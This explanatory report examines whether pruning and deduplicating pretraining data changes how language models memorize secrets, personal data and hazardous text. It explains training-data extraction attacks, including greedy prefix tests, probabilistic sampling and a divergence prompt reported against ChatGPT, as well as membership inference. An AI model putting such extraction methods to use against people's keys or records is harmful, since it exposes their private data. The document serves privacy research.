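# Whether pruning pretraining data changes which sensitive content language models memorize

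## How training text is cut down and which sensitive content it contains

Data pruning removes part of a language model's training text, before or during training, to save computation or improve the quality of what remains. Developers discard most of the web pages they collect. The remaining pages still contain some passwords, personal details and dangerous technical knowledge, and a trained model can sometimes reproduce pieces of its training text word for word, which researchers call verbatim memorization. Pruning could reduce or worsen this problem, because it removes some of the sensitive text but makes each surviving piece a larger share of the training data.

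Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model. The developer assembles a corpus, which now runs to trillions of words of text, and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. Tokens are whole words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary of some 50,000 to 150,000 entries. Loss measures the model's error. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the average loss. An epoch is one complete pass over the corpus.

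Perplexity restates loss on a scale that is easier to read. For a passage z of n tokens it is the exponential of the average loss per token:

PPL(z) = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log P(tⱼ | t₁ … tⱼ₋₁) )

A model that gives every token in a passage a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20 on that passage, equivalent to picking each token from twenty equally likely options. Boilerplate has low perplexity, while garbled or highly unusual text has high perplexity.

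In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe data pruning as scoring every piece of the corpus, ranking the pieces by score, and keeping the bottom, middle or top of the ranking. The aim is for a model trained on the kept part to perform as well as one trained on everything, or better. In their experiments, a small model trained on the middle half of the perplexity ranking slightly outperformed one trained on the full corpus. The share of tokens kept is the retention fraction, here 50 percent. "Pruning" can also mean deleting parts of a trained network, as in *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026), which does this to stop the network leaking private data.

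### From web page to training sequence

An invented example is a small firm's contact page that shows an employee's name, email address and phone number. The code behind the page contains a key that lets it call a mapping service. A copy is in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers start from. The path such a page would take is easiest to trace in Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for nearly every step.

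The first step is text extraction, in which a program strips out the page's code and layout and keeps the readable text, so that markup does not use up training tokens. The mapping key is in the code, so this step probably removes it, but a key pasted into the visible text of a programming tutorial would stay.

Rule-based filters then discard pages that look like junk. The Olmo 3 rules remove pages from blocked addresses, very short and very long pages, pages with too few letters and digits or too much internal repetition, and pages not in English. The length rule removed 103.4 billion documents, about 40 percent of the starting pool, and would probably remove a sparse contact page. Another rule deletes single lines with too many digits, which might remove a phone number but leave the name. Nobody designed these rules to protect privacy. Together they cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion.

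Deduplication removes repeated documents or passages to avoid spending computation on the same text more than once. Ettinger and colleagues worked from 104 Common Crawl crawls, which visit many of the same sites, so one unchanged contact page could appear dozens of times. Removing exact copies reduced the pool from 38.7 to 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-copies, such as pages that differ only in a header, reduced it to 9.8 billion. A third pass removed repeated stretches of 500 bytes or more inside the remaining documents, about 14 percent of the text. Email addresses and access keys are far shorter than 500 bytes, so one that recurs on otherwise different pages can remain after all three passes.

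After cleaning the data, the developers score the remaining documents for quality to get a better model from a fixed training budget. A small classifier, trained to recognize text that resembles good explanations and helpful answers, ranks the documents within each of 24 topics. The developers then drop the lowest-ranked text and repeat the best of it up to seven times. Of the 9.7 billion documents in the cleaned pool, 3.15 billion were used in training. A language model can replace the classifier by ranking documents by perplexity.

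Tokenization turns the text into tokens, joins the documents end to end with a marker between them, and cuts them into fixed-length sequences, which are 8,192 tokens long for Olmo 3. Marion and colleagues score the text after this cut, in sequences of 2,048 tokens, so a sequence they keep or drop can contain the end of one document and the start of another.

About one in eighty of Olmo 3's 252.6 billion initial web documents reached the model. This ratio overstates the loss of distinct content, because many of those documents were repeat crawls of the same pages. In tokens, the web part of the training mix is 55 percent as large as the cleaned pool (4.51 trillion against 8.14 trillion). The mix counts repeated text each time it recurs, so the fraction of the cleaned pool that was kept is below 55 percent.

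Reflection, the developer of the open-weight model Beam, gives more recent figures in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Removing exact copies cut 245 billion web pages to 97 billion. The team then sorted the pages by subject and processed each subject separately. The table gives the volume of Beam's web text in trillions of tokens, excluding languages other than English. The last column divides the final volume by the first.

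| Subject | After exact deduplication | After near-copies go | After rules | After quality classifiers | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 100.8 | 47.0 | 14.9 | 6.7 | 7% |
| Science and engineering | 6.9 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 33% |
| Code | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 19% |
| Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 (no classifier) | 35% |
| All | 111.0 | 52.7 | 19.5 | 9.7 | 9% |

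This unevenness matters for sensitive content because web pages about code, where one would expect to find access keys, kept nearly three times as large a share of their text as general English did. Scientific pages kept five times as large a share. Pipelines also differ. Exact deduplication alone kept 40 percent of Beam's pages and 33 percent of Olmo 3's, but only 22 percent in *CuraWeb* (2026), which cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. The three teams started from different crawls and ran their steps in different orders, so none of these numbers is a fixed property of web text.

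### Secrets, personal data and hazardous text

Sensitive content is an umbrella for three things that occur in a corpus in quite different ways.

A secret is a string that protects something only as long as few people know it, such as a password or an API key, which a program sends to an online service to identify the caller. Secrets are short and, when well made, random. A key of 32 hexadecimal digits has 16³², or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values, so a model that outputs the right one unprompted must have seen it in its training text. Only verbatim memorization of secrets is dangerous, because a key with one wrong character is useless to a thief.

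Many secrets are rare, but a secret's copy count, the number of times it occurs in the corpus, can reach tens of thousands. The best count of secrets comes from *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025), which scanned 2.67 billion pages from a single Common Crawl archive. (Despite the title, the scan did not cover DeepSeek's own corpus, which is not public.) The scanner tried each candidate on the service it belonged to and counted only those that still worked. It found 11,908 working secrets on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in a thousand. Some 63 percent occurred on more than one page, and one key for the service WalkScore occurred 57,029 times. Leon scanned the raw pages, including their code, so text extraction would have removed many of these keys before any model trained on them. However, the count leaves out expired keys,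 which a model can memorize just as well.

Personal data are facts tied to an identifiable person, such as an address, a birthday or a diagnosis. They are also usually short, but they are seldom random, and they appear with a name that someone can use to prompt a model for them. Some recur across staff pages, directories and news reports, while others occur once. To build *Hubble*, a set of models for studying memorization, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted artificial biographies with nine attributes each in a pretraining corpus, along with real court cases and chat logs. They included the chats because a model may reveal something about a person that no single sentence in its training text states.

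Developers try to remove personal data from training text, and they largely succeed when the data follow a fixed pattern. In a sample from the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a public web corpus, *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) found placeholders for removed personal data in 3.74 percent of documents and a remaining email address in only 0.009 percent. But *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of a large web-scraped dataset, warns that automatic detectors miss personal information that does not match a pattern, and found that one detector flagged random digits as bank accounts. Ettinger and colleagues screened their academic PDFs for personal data by asking whether each document was of a type meant for the public, so a conference paper listing its authors' employers passed but a bank statement with the same facts did not. They describe no such screen for their web pages.

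Hazardous text conveys knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, for example with biological agents. Its harm, unlike that of the other two kinds, does not depend on exact wording. A model that can explain a dangerous procedure in its own words is as much of a problem as one that recites a manual, and it can piece the explanation together from many documents that are not alarming individually. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests for such knowledge with exam-style questions rather than by trying to make the model recite text.

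The amount of hazardous text in a corpus depends on how broadly "hazardous" is defined. The stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance* drops every document that contains at least two terms from a list built around biological threats, and it removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. Much of that must be harmless biology. On a second, smaller corpus, the team also ran a classifier on the flagged documents, and it cleared nearly half of them. *BioTIER* (2026), a proposed classification of biological risk, separates a very small set of topics linked to catastrophe from a much larger body of research with both good and bad uses. A developer would be looking for a few documents under the narrow definition and a sizeable share of the scientific literature under the broad one.

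### Three possible effects of pruning

Pruning might reduce the memorization of sensitive content, concentrate it in what remains, or move it to other content. The first two outcomes depend on how pruning changes a string's relative frequency, which is its copy count divided by the size of the corpus. If pruning keeps a fraction r of the corpus and a fraction s of the string's copies, its relative frequency changes by a factor of s/r. Deduplication tends to push s below r for text with many copies. But a secret with a single copy is either removed or becomes 1/r times as frequent, which is about eleven times for Beam's web pipeline, where r is 9 percent.

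The simpler argument is that pruning reduces memorization, because fewer copies of a string give a model fewer chances to learn it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists the removal of duplicates among its safety measures, "to mitigate memorization risks". Choosing carefully what to remove also helps, at least in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) used a classifier to predict which sequences a model would memorize. Removing the riskiest tenth lowered memorization by 41 to 50 percent on two datasets and removed almost all of it on three others, while removing a random tenth changed it by 7 percent or less. But that classifier was designed to predict memorization, and there is no particular reason to expect a pruning score based on quality to pick out the same sequences.

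Wei and colleagues raise the concern that pruning concentrates the sensitive strings that remain. They found that memorization depends on how often a string occurs relative to the size of the corpus, so a model learns a one-off password more firmly when there is less other text around it. Repetition can add to the effect. Marion and colleagues trained their small models for a fixed 33 billion tokens, about 4.4 epochs of the full corpus. On the 30 percent subset, the same number of tokens is more than fourteen epochs, so the model trains on any secret that survives pruning more than three times as often.

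*Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in language models, argues that this kind of threat is overrated. It claims that text appearing fewer than four times in training poses no significant risk, partly because developers now train for very few epochs on very large corpora. The premise about epochs is less accurate now, since Beam made 2.3 passes over its code and Olmo 3 repeats its best web text up to seven times. A string that deduplication has reduced to a single copy can therefore still appear four or more times in training if it is on a page with a high quality score.

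The remaining possibility is that removing the most easily memorized text frees up some of a model's fixed number of weights to memorize other text, perhaps text it would not have memorized otherwise. The fine-tuning result is some evidence against this, because on three of the five datasets the model memorized almost nothing new in place of the removed sequences. However, fine-tuning runs are small, and a pretraining run over trillions of tokens includes far more text that the model could memorize instead.

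## How extraction attacks measure what a model has memorized

Finding out which of these outcomes pruning produces requires measuring memorization. The usual method is an extraction attack, in which researchers query a model to get it to output strings from its training data. They mostly attack models whose training corpus is public, because they can then look up each output in the corpus.

### The fifty-token test

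The standard test splits a 100-token passage from the training corpus in half. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens (the prefix) and has it generate 50 more. The passage counts as extractable if the generated tokens exactly match the second half (the suffix). The model uses greedy decoding, outputting the token it assigns the highest probability at each step, so a given prefix always produces the same output.

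*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if the model outputs s under greedy decoding when prompted with a k-token passage p that directly precedes s in the training data. In the paper's example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model completes "My phone number is" with the correct digits, the number is extractable with four words of context.

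The suffix has to be long enough that the model is unlikely to produce it by chance. To find a safe length, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, compared a large training set with news articles written later. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared stretch longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to 50. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, calls 50 tokens, or about 37 words, the field standard, but most secrets are much shorter.

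Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues ran the first large attack of this kind without using the training data, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). They had OpenAI's GPT-2 write 600,000 samples of text and ranked them by signs of memorization, such as low perplexity on text that an ordinary compression program could not shrink much. They then checked 1,800 of the highest-ranked samples by web search and with the help of GPT-2's creators. Of these, 604 contained memorized text, including private individuals' contact details and long random identifiers, some of which occurred in only one training document. The team called a string k-eidetic memorized if a model can be made to output it although it occurs in at most k training documents. The case k = 1 matters most for pruning, since deduplication does not remove text that occurs only once. *On the Effectiveness of Membership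 Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) uses a benchmark of 100-token sequences that each occur only once in the Pile, a public training corpus of about 800 gigabytes.

The 604 examples were a tiny part of GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text. Two years later, Carlini, Lee and colleagues prompted models with true prefixes from the training data and got a much higher figure, estimating that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, had memorized at least 1 percent of the Pile. The gap could have arisen because attackers without the corpus could not find the right prompts, or because they were already extracting a lot of training text and could not confirm it. Nasr and colleagues found that the second explanation was mostly right. They prompted open models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia and looked up the outputs in an index of the training data. On a sample of passages from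 the Pile, the prefix test extracted 5,010 from GPT-J. Random prompting recovered 1,799 of these, along with 618 that the prefix test had missed. The prefix test is therefore a fair guide to what an attacker could get, though it is not a strict upper limit.

The same team also tested the 2023 version of ChatGPT that ran on gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI had not published its training data, so the researchers counted 50-token matches with nine terabytes of public web text. Under ordinary prompting, 0.02 percent of output tokens were in such matches. A prompt that made the model abandon its chat style raised the rate about 150-fold, and the team recovered more than 10,000 distinct strings with 200 dollars of queries. The attack did not work on the other production models they tried.

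Results also depend on prompt length. In a sample that Carlini, Lee and colleagues weighted towards repeated text, GPT-J completed 33 percent of the sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65 percent when given 450. A failed extraction therefore shows only that one prompt did not work. Comparisons between pruned and unpruned models have to use the same prompt length.

### Replacing yes or no with a probability

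Greedy decoding gives one answer per prefix, but most chatbots choose each token at random in proportion to its probability, and users can ask again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore compute the probability p that a single query produces the whole suffix. It is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token in turn:

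p = P(t₅₁ | t₁ … t₅₀) × P(t₅₂ | t₁ … t₅₁) × … × P(t₁₀₀ | t₁ … t₉₉)

Nobody has to sample anything to find p. The tester feeds the whole passage to the model once and reads off the probabilities. The chance that the suffix appears at least once in n independent queries is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model is almost certain of 47 of the 50 tokens in a suffix but gives the correct token a probability of only 0.1 at the other three positions, where it ranks another token higher. The probability p of sampling the whole suffix is then about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Greedy decoding takes the wrong token at the first of these positions, so the string fails the standard test for memorization every time. With random sampling, 693 queries give an even chance of seeing the string, since 1 − 0.999⁶⁹³ is just over 0.5, and 2,995 queries give a 95 percent chance. An attacker who can check each guess,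 for instance by trying a password, needs only one correct sample.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues found a real case in which greedy decoding failed to extract a suffix that random sampling could extract easily. Under greedy decoding, Pythia 12B, one of a family of open models trained on the Pile, produced the first 36 tokens of the suffix correctly but got the 37th wrong, ranking the correct token second. Under random sampling, it produced the complete suffix with a probability of 16.2 percent, or about once in six queries. Across 10,000 emails from the Pile, greedy decoding extracted 1.3 percent from Pythia 2.8B, while 9.04 percent were extractable with unlimited queries.

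Greedy decoding can also exaggerate the risk. An attacker sampling from Pythia 2.8B needed more than 17 queries to match the greedy rate with an even chance of success per string, so a strict query limit would keep actual leakage below the rate measured by the standard test. Greedy decoding and sampling can even rank models differently. Pythia 1B leaked more than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding but less under sampling at every number of queries. A study that compared a pruned model with an unpruned one by greedy decoding alone could likewise misjudge which one leaks more.

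Probabilistic tests still need a cut-off. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) counts a passage as extracted if p reaches a chosen minimum. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) set that minimum at 0.001 and also accept outputs that differ from the true suffix by a few token insertions, deletions or replacements. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, LLaMA 1 13B produced the exact text with a probability of 14.3 percent. Including two close variants raised the total to 35.8 percent.

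A 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants with at most two replaced tokens, and estimating their combined probability by sampling can take around 100,000 outputs per passage. Beam search instead extends many continuations in parallel and keeps only the 20 or so most probable at each step. Adding up the probabilities of the close matches among them gives a guaranteed minimum for the combined probability, with about as much computation as generating 20 samples. On Wikipedia passages, this raised the share measured as extractable from the open model OLMo 2 32B from 1.42 to 2.57 percent.

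Whether near matches should count depends on the content. A court record with two altered words still reveals the same facts about the same person, but a secret such as a password has to be exact. A study of secrets should therefore report the exact-match figure. Reporting only that figure for personal data in running prose would understate the leak.

### Comparison with text the model never saw

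A model can correctly complete a passage it hasn't memorized if the passage is easy to predict. Carlini, Lee and colleagues checked for this by giving their Pile prompts to GPT-2, which was not trained on the Pile. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of them, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size that was trained on the Pile completed 40 percent.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch, collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete from the first half, deleted every exact occurrence from the corpus and trained again. The new models still completed about 40 percent of the deleted sequences. Some of these sequences had near-copies elsewhere in the corpus, some shared shorter stretches with other documents, and others followed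 simple patterns such as counting. When the team also deleted windows of text that partly overlapped the sequences, the figure fell to about 1 percent. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on a model with a billion parameters and found that many of the completed passages were software licences and other boilerplate.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, argue that extraction is sound evidence if researchers compare it with a control set of similar text that the model cannot have seen. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before OLMo 2's training cutoff and 5,000 from the year after. With 10-token suffixes, the 32B model reproduced 7.54 percent of the training passages, but the false-positive rate derived from the controls was 1.84 percent, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could be due to predictable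 text rather than memorization. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, and the 0.04 came from a single control passage that turned out to contain older text.

For probabilistic extraction, they use the controls to set the cut-off. They give each of N control passages a score, here its probability p, and compute for each candidate passage

(1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

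A candidate string counts as memorized if its p-value, computed by comparing it with control strings the model has not seen, is no larger than the false-positive rate chosen in advance. With 5,000 controls, the lowest rate the test can guarantee is 1 in 5,001, or 0.02 percent. The comparison also prevents strings from counting as extractable merely because a chatbot will repeat almost any sentence on request. The chatbot repeats unseen sentences just as reliably, so the controls score as high as the candidates and no candidate passes.

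In a separate experiment on whole books, the controls were recent books by the same authors. For *The Da Vinci Code* and the model Llama 3.1 70B, text covering 68.5 percent of the book scored higher than anything in the control, but only 12.3 percent was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 queries. A passage at the cut-off for this book, a probability of 10⁻²¹, would take about 3 × 10²¹ queries to produce. The team therefore reserves "extractable" for text that scores higher than the control and that a realistic number of queries would produce.

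The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Most of the surprising completions in the retraining experiment disappeared once the near-copies were removed, which is also what Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues argue. Studies of pruning still need to account for the result, because deleting a document does not guarantee that a model can no longer complete it.

A control set would also help with secrets, for which the 50-token rule is impractical. The rule uses length as a stand-in for unpredictability, but a random key is unpredictable even though it is short. The natural controls would be random keys in the same format that do not appear in the corpus. A seven-digit phone number is a harder case, because a random guess has a one in ten million chance of being right. A model that gives the correct number a probability of 0.001 does ten thousand times better than random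 guessing, but models do not give all digits equal probability, so a tester would still need to know what probabilities they give to numbers they have never seen.

### What extraction misses

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record and tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether it was in the training data. Confirming this can be harmful in itself, for example if the training data came from a clinic's patient files. The simplest attack treats a low loss as a sign of membership, but predictable text has a low loss even if the model never trained on it. Stronger attacks train many reference models, some with the record and some without, and compare the target model's loss on the record with the losses of both groups.

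Researchers usually report the success of a membership inference attack as an AUC, the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen member of the training set a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, pretrained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters to run one of the strongest known attacks. When the models trained for one pass over the amount of data considered optimal for their size, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model.

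One of their comparisons comes close to a pruning experiment. When a model with 44 million parameters made one pass over a full dataset, the attack had an AUC of 0.620. When the same architecture made two passes over a random half, for the same total amount of training, the AUC rose to 0.744, meaning that records in that half were easier to detect. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the second pass from that of the smaller dataset, and a random half differs from a half selected by a quality score.

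Membership inference detects traces of training text that are too weak for the model to reproduce the text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues found no correlation between vulnerability to membership inference and vulnerability to extraction, so a low membership inference AUC does not rule out extraction, and vice versa.

Counterfactual memorization measures how much better a model predicts a string because that string was in its training data. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a document x as

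mem(x) = average score on x of models trained with x − average score on x of models trained without x

A model's score on a document is the share of the document's tokens it predicts correctly. To compare the average score of models that had seen a document with the average of those that had not, the team trained 400 models per corpus, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Roughly 100 models had therefore seen any given document and 300 had not. The difference between the two averages was 0.65 for a news item in capital letters. It was 0.04 for an automatically generated page about stock options, because models that had not seen that page had seen others almost identical to it.

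If a model recites a software licence, an extraction test does not show whether any particular copy was responsible. Counterfactual memorization measures how much better a model predicts a document when it has trained on it than when it has not, so it can also detect a document that the model predicts far better after training but never recites for 50 tokens in a row. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) uses the same definition and treats only a large difference as evidence of memorization.

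The definition fits pruning well, since pruning removes documents and counterfactual memorization measures how removing a document changes the model's predictions. If a document has a score near zero, deleting that copy alone would hardly change how well a model predicts it. However, the method requires training hundreds of models, which is not feasible for a large pretraining run. Zhang and colleagues used models of about 112 million parameters that made 60 passes over their data, far more than is normal.

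### The share of strings and their total number

Pruning can raise the share of training strings that an attacker can extract while lowering the total number of extractable strings. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million distinct strings, and 0.9 percent of them, or 900,000, are extractable from a model trained on it. A developer then prunes the corpus to 30 million of these strings and trains a new model, from which 2 percent of the remaining strings are extractable. The share has more than doubled, but the total has fallen to 600,000.

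The total number of extractable strings is the number of strings kept multiplied by the extractable share. If pruning keeps a fraction r of the strings, the total falls as long as the share grows by a factor of less than 1/r, which is 3.3 in this example. A person whose record survived the pruning is worse off, because an attacker's chance of extracting it has risen from 0.9 to 2 percent. Someone whose record the developer deleted is better off, provided no near-copy remains. A regulator counting exposed people would see an improvement.

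A study that tests only surviving strings would report the rise in the extractable share from 0.9 to 2 percent, but not the fall in the total number of extractable strings. Choosing the test strings before pruning avoids this problem. The extractable share of the original 100 million strings falls from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, assuming none of the deleted strings can still be extracted.

The total amount memorized could also stay the same. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which have no patterns to learn, so the models could only memorize them. GPT-style models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter, however much data they were trained on. Halving such a corpus would therefore double the memorized share and leave the total unchanged, as long as the remaining half still fills the model. With real text, however,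 models begin to generalize once their capacity fills, and unintended memorization then declines.

Other studies let a model write freely and report the share of its output that copies the training data. This share is a poor guide to how much distinct text the model has memorized. Nasr and colleagues found that Pythia 1.4B at first produced more distinct memorized text than GPT-J, but after long querying it increasingly repeated itself and GPT-J overtook it. They also tested a version of Pythia 1.4B trained on a deduplicated corpus. Memorized text made up 0.578 percent of its output, against 0.453 percent for the ordinary version, but its estimated total of distinct memorized strings was slightly lower, at 4.15 million against 4.37 million. That 5 percent difference is too small to rely on, because the estimates are loose lower bounds. The same method had predicted about 3.6 million strings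 for GPT-J, but the team extracted more than 30 million by generating 500 times as much text.

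## What removing duplicates does to extraction

The similar results for the two versions of Pythia 1.4B are surprising, because earlier experiments had found that deduplication cut the copying of training text by a factor of ten or more. The larger Pythia 6.9B shows the same pattern, with Nasr and colleagues estimating about 6.76 million distinct memorized strings both with and without deduplication. They concluded that the deduplication had been too coarse. The effect on extraction therefore depends on what the software counts as a duplicate and how much it deletes when it finds one.

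### How software finds duplicates

Comparing every pair of documents is impractical, since a billion documents form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs. Developers mostly use suffix arrays, MinHash or Bloom filters instead.

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) uses a suffix array to find passages that match exactly. The method joins all the documents of a corpus into one long sequence and sorts its suffixes alphabetically, where a suffix is everything from a given position to the end. For the word "banana" the sorted suffixes are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana, and the array stores only their starting positions, 6, 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3. Suffixes that begin with the same passage sort next to each other, as the two that begin with "ana" do here, so the program can find repeats by reading down the array once and comparing neighbours. When two neighbours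 share at least their first 50 tokens, it deletes the shared passage from one of the two documents and keeps the rest of both.

The team chose a threshold of 50 tokens after checking 25-token matches by hand and finding no false positives. Like Olmo 3's 500-byte rule, this threshold misses a repeated access key unless the text around it also repeats.

Exact matching can miss near-duplicates that differ in scattered words. Lee and colleagues give the example of two pages advertising flights, identical except for the cities, dates and number of flights a week. MinHash, which compares whole documents, is designed for such cases. It first breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words, called 5-grams. The similarity s of two documents is their Jaccard index, the number of 5-grams they share divided by the number of distinct 5-grams in the two combined.

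Computing s for every pair would take too long, so the program estimates it. A hash function turns each 5-gram into a number that looks random, and the program keeps the smallest number for each document. Every 5-gram in the two documents is equally likely to receive the smallest number overall, and the documents agree only if that 5-gram occurs in both, so they agree with probability s. The program repeats this with many hash functions and sorts the results into r buckets of b numbers each. Two documents become a potential match if they agree on every number in at least one bucket. They agree on a whole bucket with probability sᵇ, so the chance of a potential match is

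1 − (1 − sᵇ)ʳ

Lee and colleagues used 450 buckets of 20, which takes 9,000 hashes per document. *FineWeb2* (2025), the public web corpus mentioned earlier, uses 14 buckets of 8, or 112 hashes. The formula gives these chances of a potential match:

| Similarity of two documents | 450 buckets of 20 | 14 buckets of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.6% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 99.5% | 92% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

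The settings that need less computation miss about one in twelve pairs at a similarity of 0.8 and flag many more pairs that are less alike. Lee and colleagues also checked each potential match directly, accepting only those that scored above 0.8 on both the Jaccard index and a measure based on the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other. The program then groups matching documents into clusters, and developers typically keep one document from each.

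MinHash can therefore delete text that occurs only once. If a company publishes 500 staff pages from one long template, changing only the name and phone number, the program could keep one page and delete the other 499 along with their phone numbers, even though each number appeared only once. This would accidentally protect 499 people but not the person on the remaining page.

A Bloom filter is a compact record of which pieces of text a program has already processed. It is a long row of bits that all start at zero. To record an n-gram, a run of n tokens (13 in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025)), the program applies several hash functions, each of which picks a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to one. To check an n-gram later, it looks at the same positions. If any of the bits is still zero, the n-gram is new. If all of them are one, the program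 treats the n-gram as a repeat. Other n-grams may have set those bits, so the program can mistake new text for a repeat, but it recognizes every real repeat.

The procedure in *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing ways to build training sets, reads one document at a time and splits it into paragraphs. If more than a set share of a paragraph's n-grams are already in the filter, it deletes the paragraph. Otherwise it adds the paragraph's new n-grams to the filter. If more than that share of the whole document's n-grams are repeats, it deletes the document. It therefore keeps the first copy it reads.

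A few false alarms do little harm, because the filter removes a paragraph only when many of its n-grams appear to have been seen before. An overloaded filter can do more harm. *FLUX* (2026) tested false-alarm rates from 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻¹ on about 600 billion tokens and found that the loosest settings began to delete unique text. That would also remove some secrets that appear only once, though only at random.

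The results of a Bloom filter also depend on what developers put into it. The makers of RealNews, a corpus of news articles, recorded only the first 100 characters of each document. Lee and colleagues later found that 13.6 percent of its documents were near-duplicates and 19.4 percent of its tokens were in repeated 50-token passages. Because memory is limited, developers often split a large corpus into shards and deduplicate each separately, so two copies in different shards can both survive. The result therefore depends on the number and composition of the shards, according to *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026).

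New crawls cause a similar problem, since each has to be compared with everything already in the corpus. In *PUFFER*, Yang, Aldape and Millidge describe a MinHash index that stays on disk and can add new datasets without being rebuilt. Their company, Zyphra, has used it on more than 30 billion documents.

### Retraining on deduplicated web text

Lee and colleagues ran the suffix-array and MinHash methods on C4, a corpus of 360 million web documents. C4's developers had already removed repeated paragraphs, but one 61-word sentence about wedding decorations still occurred 61,036 times. Repeated 50-token passages made up 7.18 percent of C4's tokens, and MinHash marked 3.04 percent of its documents as near-duplicates. Most clusters of near-duplicates were pairs, but 280 had more than 5,000 documents and the largest had 250,933. Computers had generated much of this text by filling in templates.

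The team then trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models for two epochs each, one on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version. They generated 100,000 unprompted samples from each model and measured the share of tokens that belonged to a 50-token run copied from the training data.

| Training data | Copied after one epoch | Copied after two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
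| C4 after MinHash | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| C4 after exact-substring removal | 0.138% | 0.168% |

This is the source of the claim that deduplication reduces memorized output tenfold. After two epochs, the reduction was about ninefold for exact-substring removal and sixfold for MinHash. During the second epoch, the copied share rose in both deduplicated models but fell in the original model. Training on the same text again may undo some of the benefit. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) offers a similar explanation for why Pythia's deduplicated models, which trained for about 1.5 epochs, memorized only slightly less than the ordinary ones.

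Deduplication helped less when the models were given prompts. Given the first 32 tokens of a duplicated training document, the original model reproduced the continuation with at most small differences more than 40 percent of the time. The deduplicated models still copied more often from documents that had duplicates in the original data than from unique ones. Carlini, Lee and colleagues later tested the same three models with the exact-match test. For strings that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original C4, exact-substring removal lowered the memorized share from 3.6 to 1.2 percent. It did not help with strings that had occurred more than about 100 times, probably because fuzzy duplicates of them remained.

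Lee and colleagues did not separate harmful from harmless copying. Much of the memorized text they examined was harmless, so the tenfold drop in copying is largely a drop in copied advertisements and boilerplate. They warned that deduplication is not enough to keep bank passwords and medical records out of a model.

Measurements of counterfactual memorization support that warning. Zhang and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on a version deduplicated with MinHash. Deduplication left the documents with the highest scores mostly unaffected, possibly because this setting removed only about 3 percent of the documents. The result is also expected because a document with many near-copies already has a low score. A court record that exists on only one page could have a high score, and deduplication would not remove it.

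### From ten copies to one

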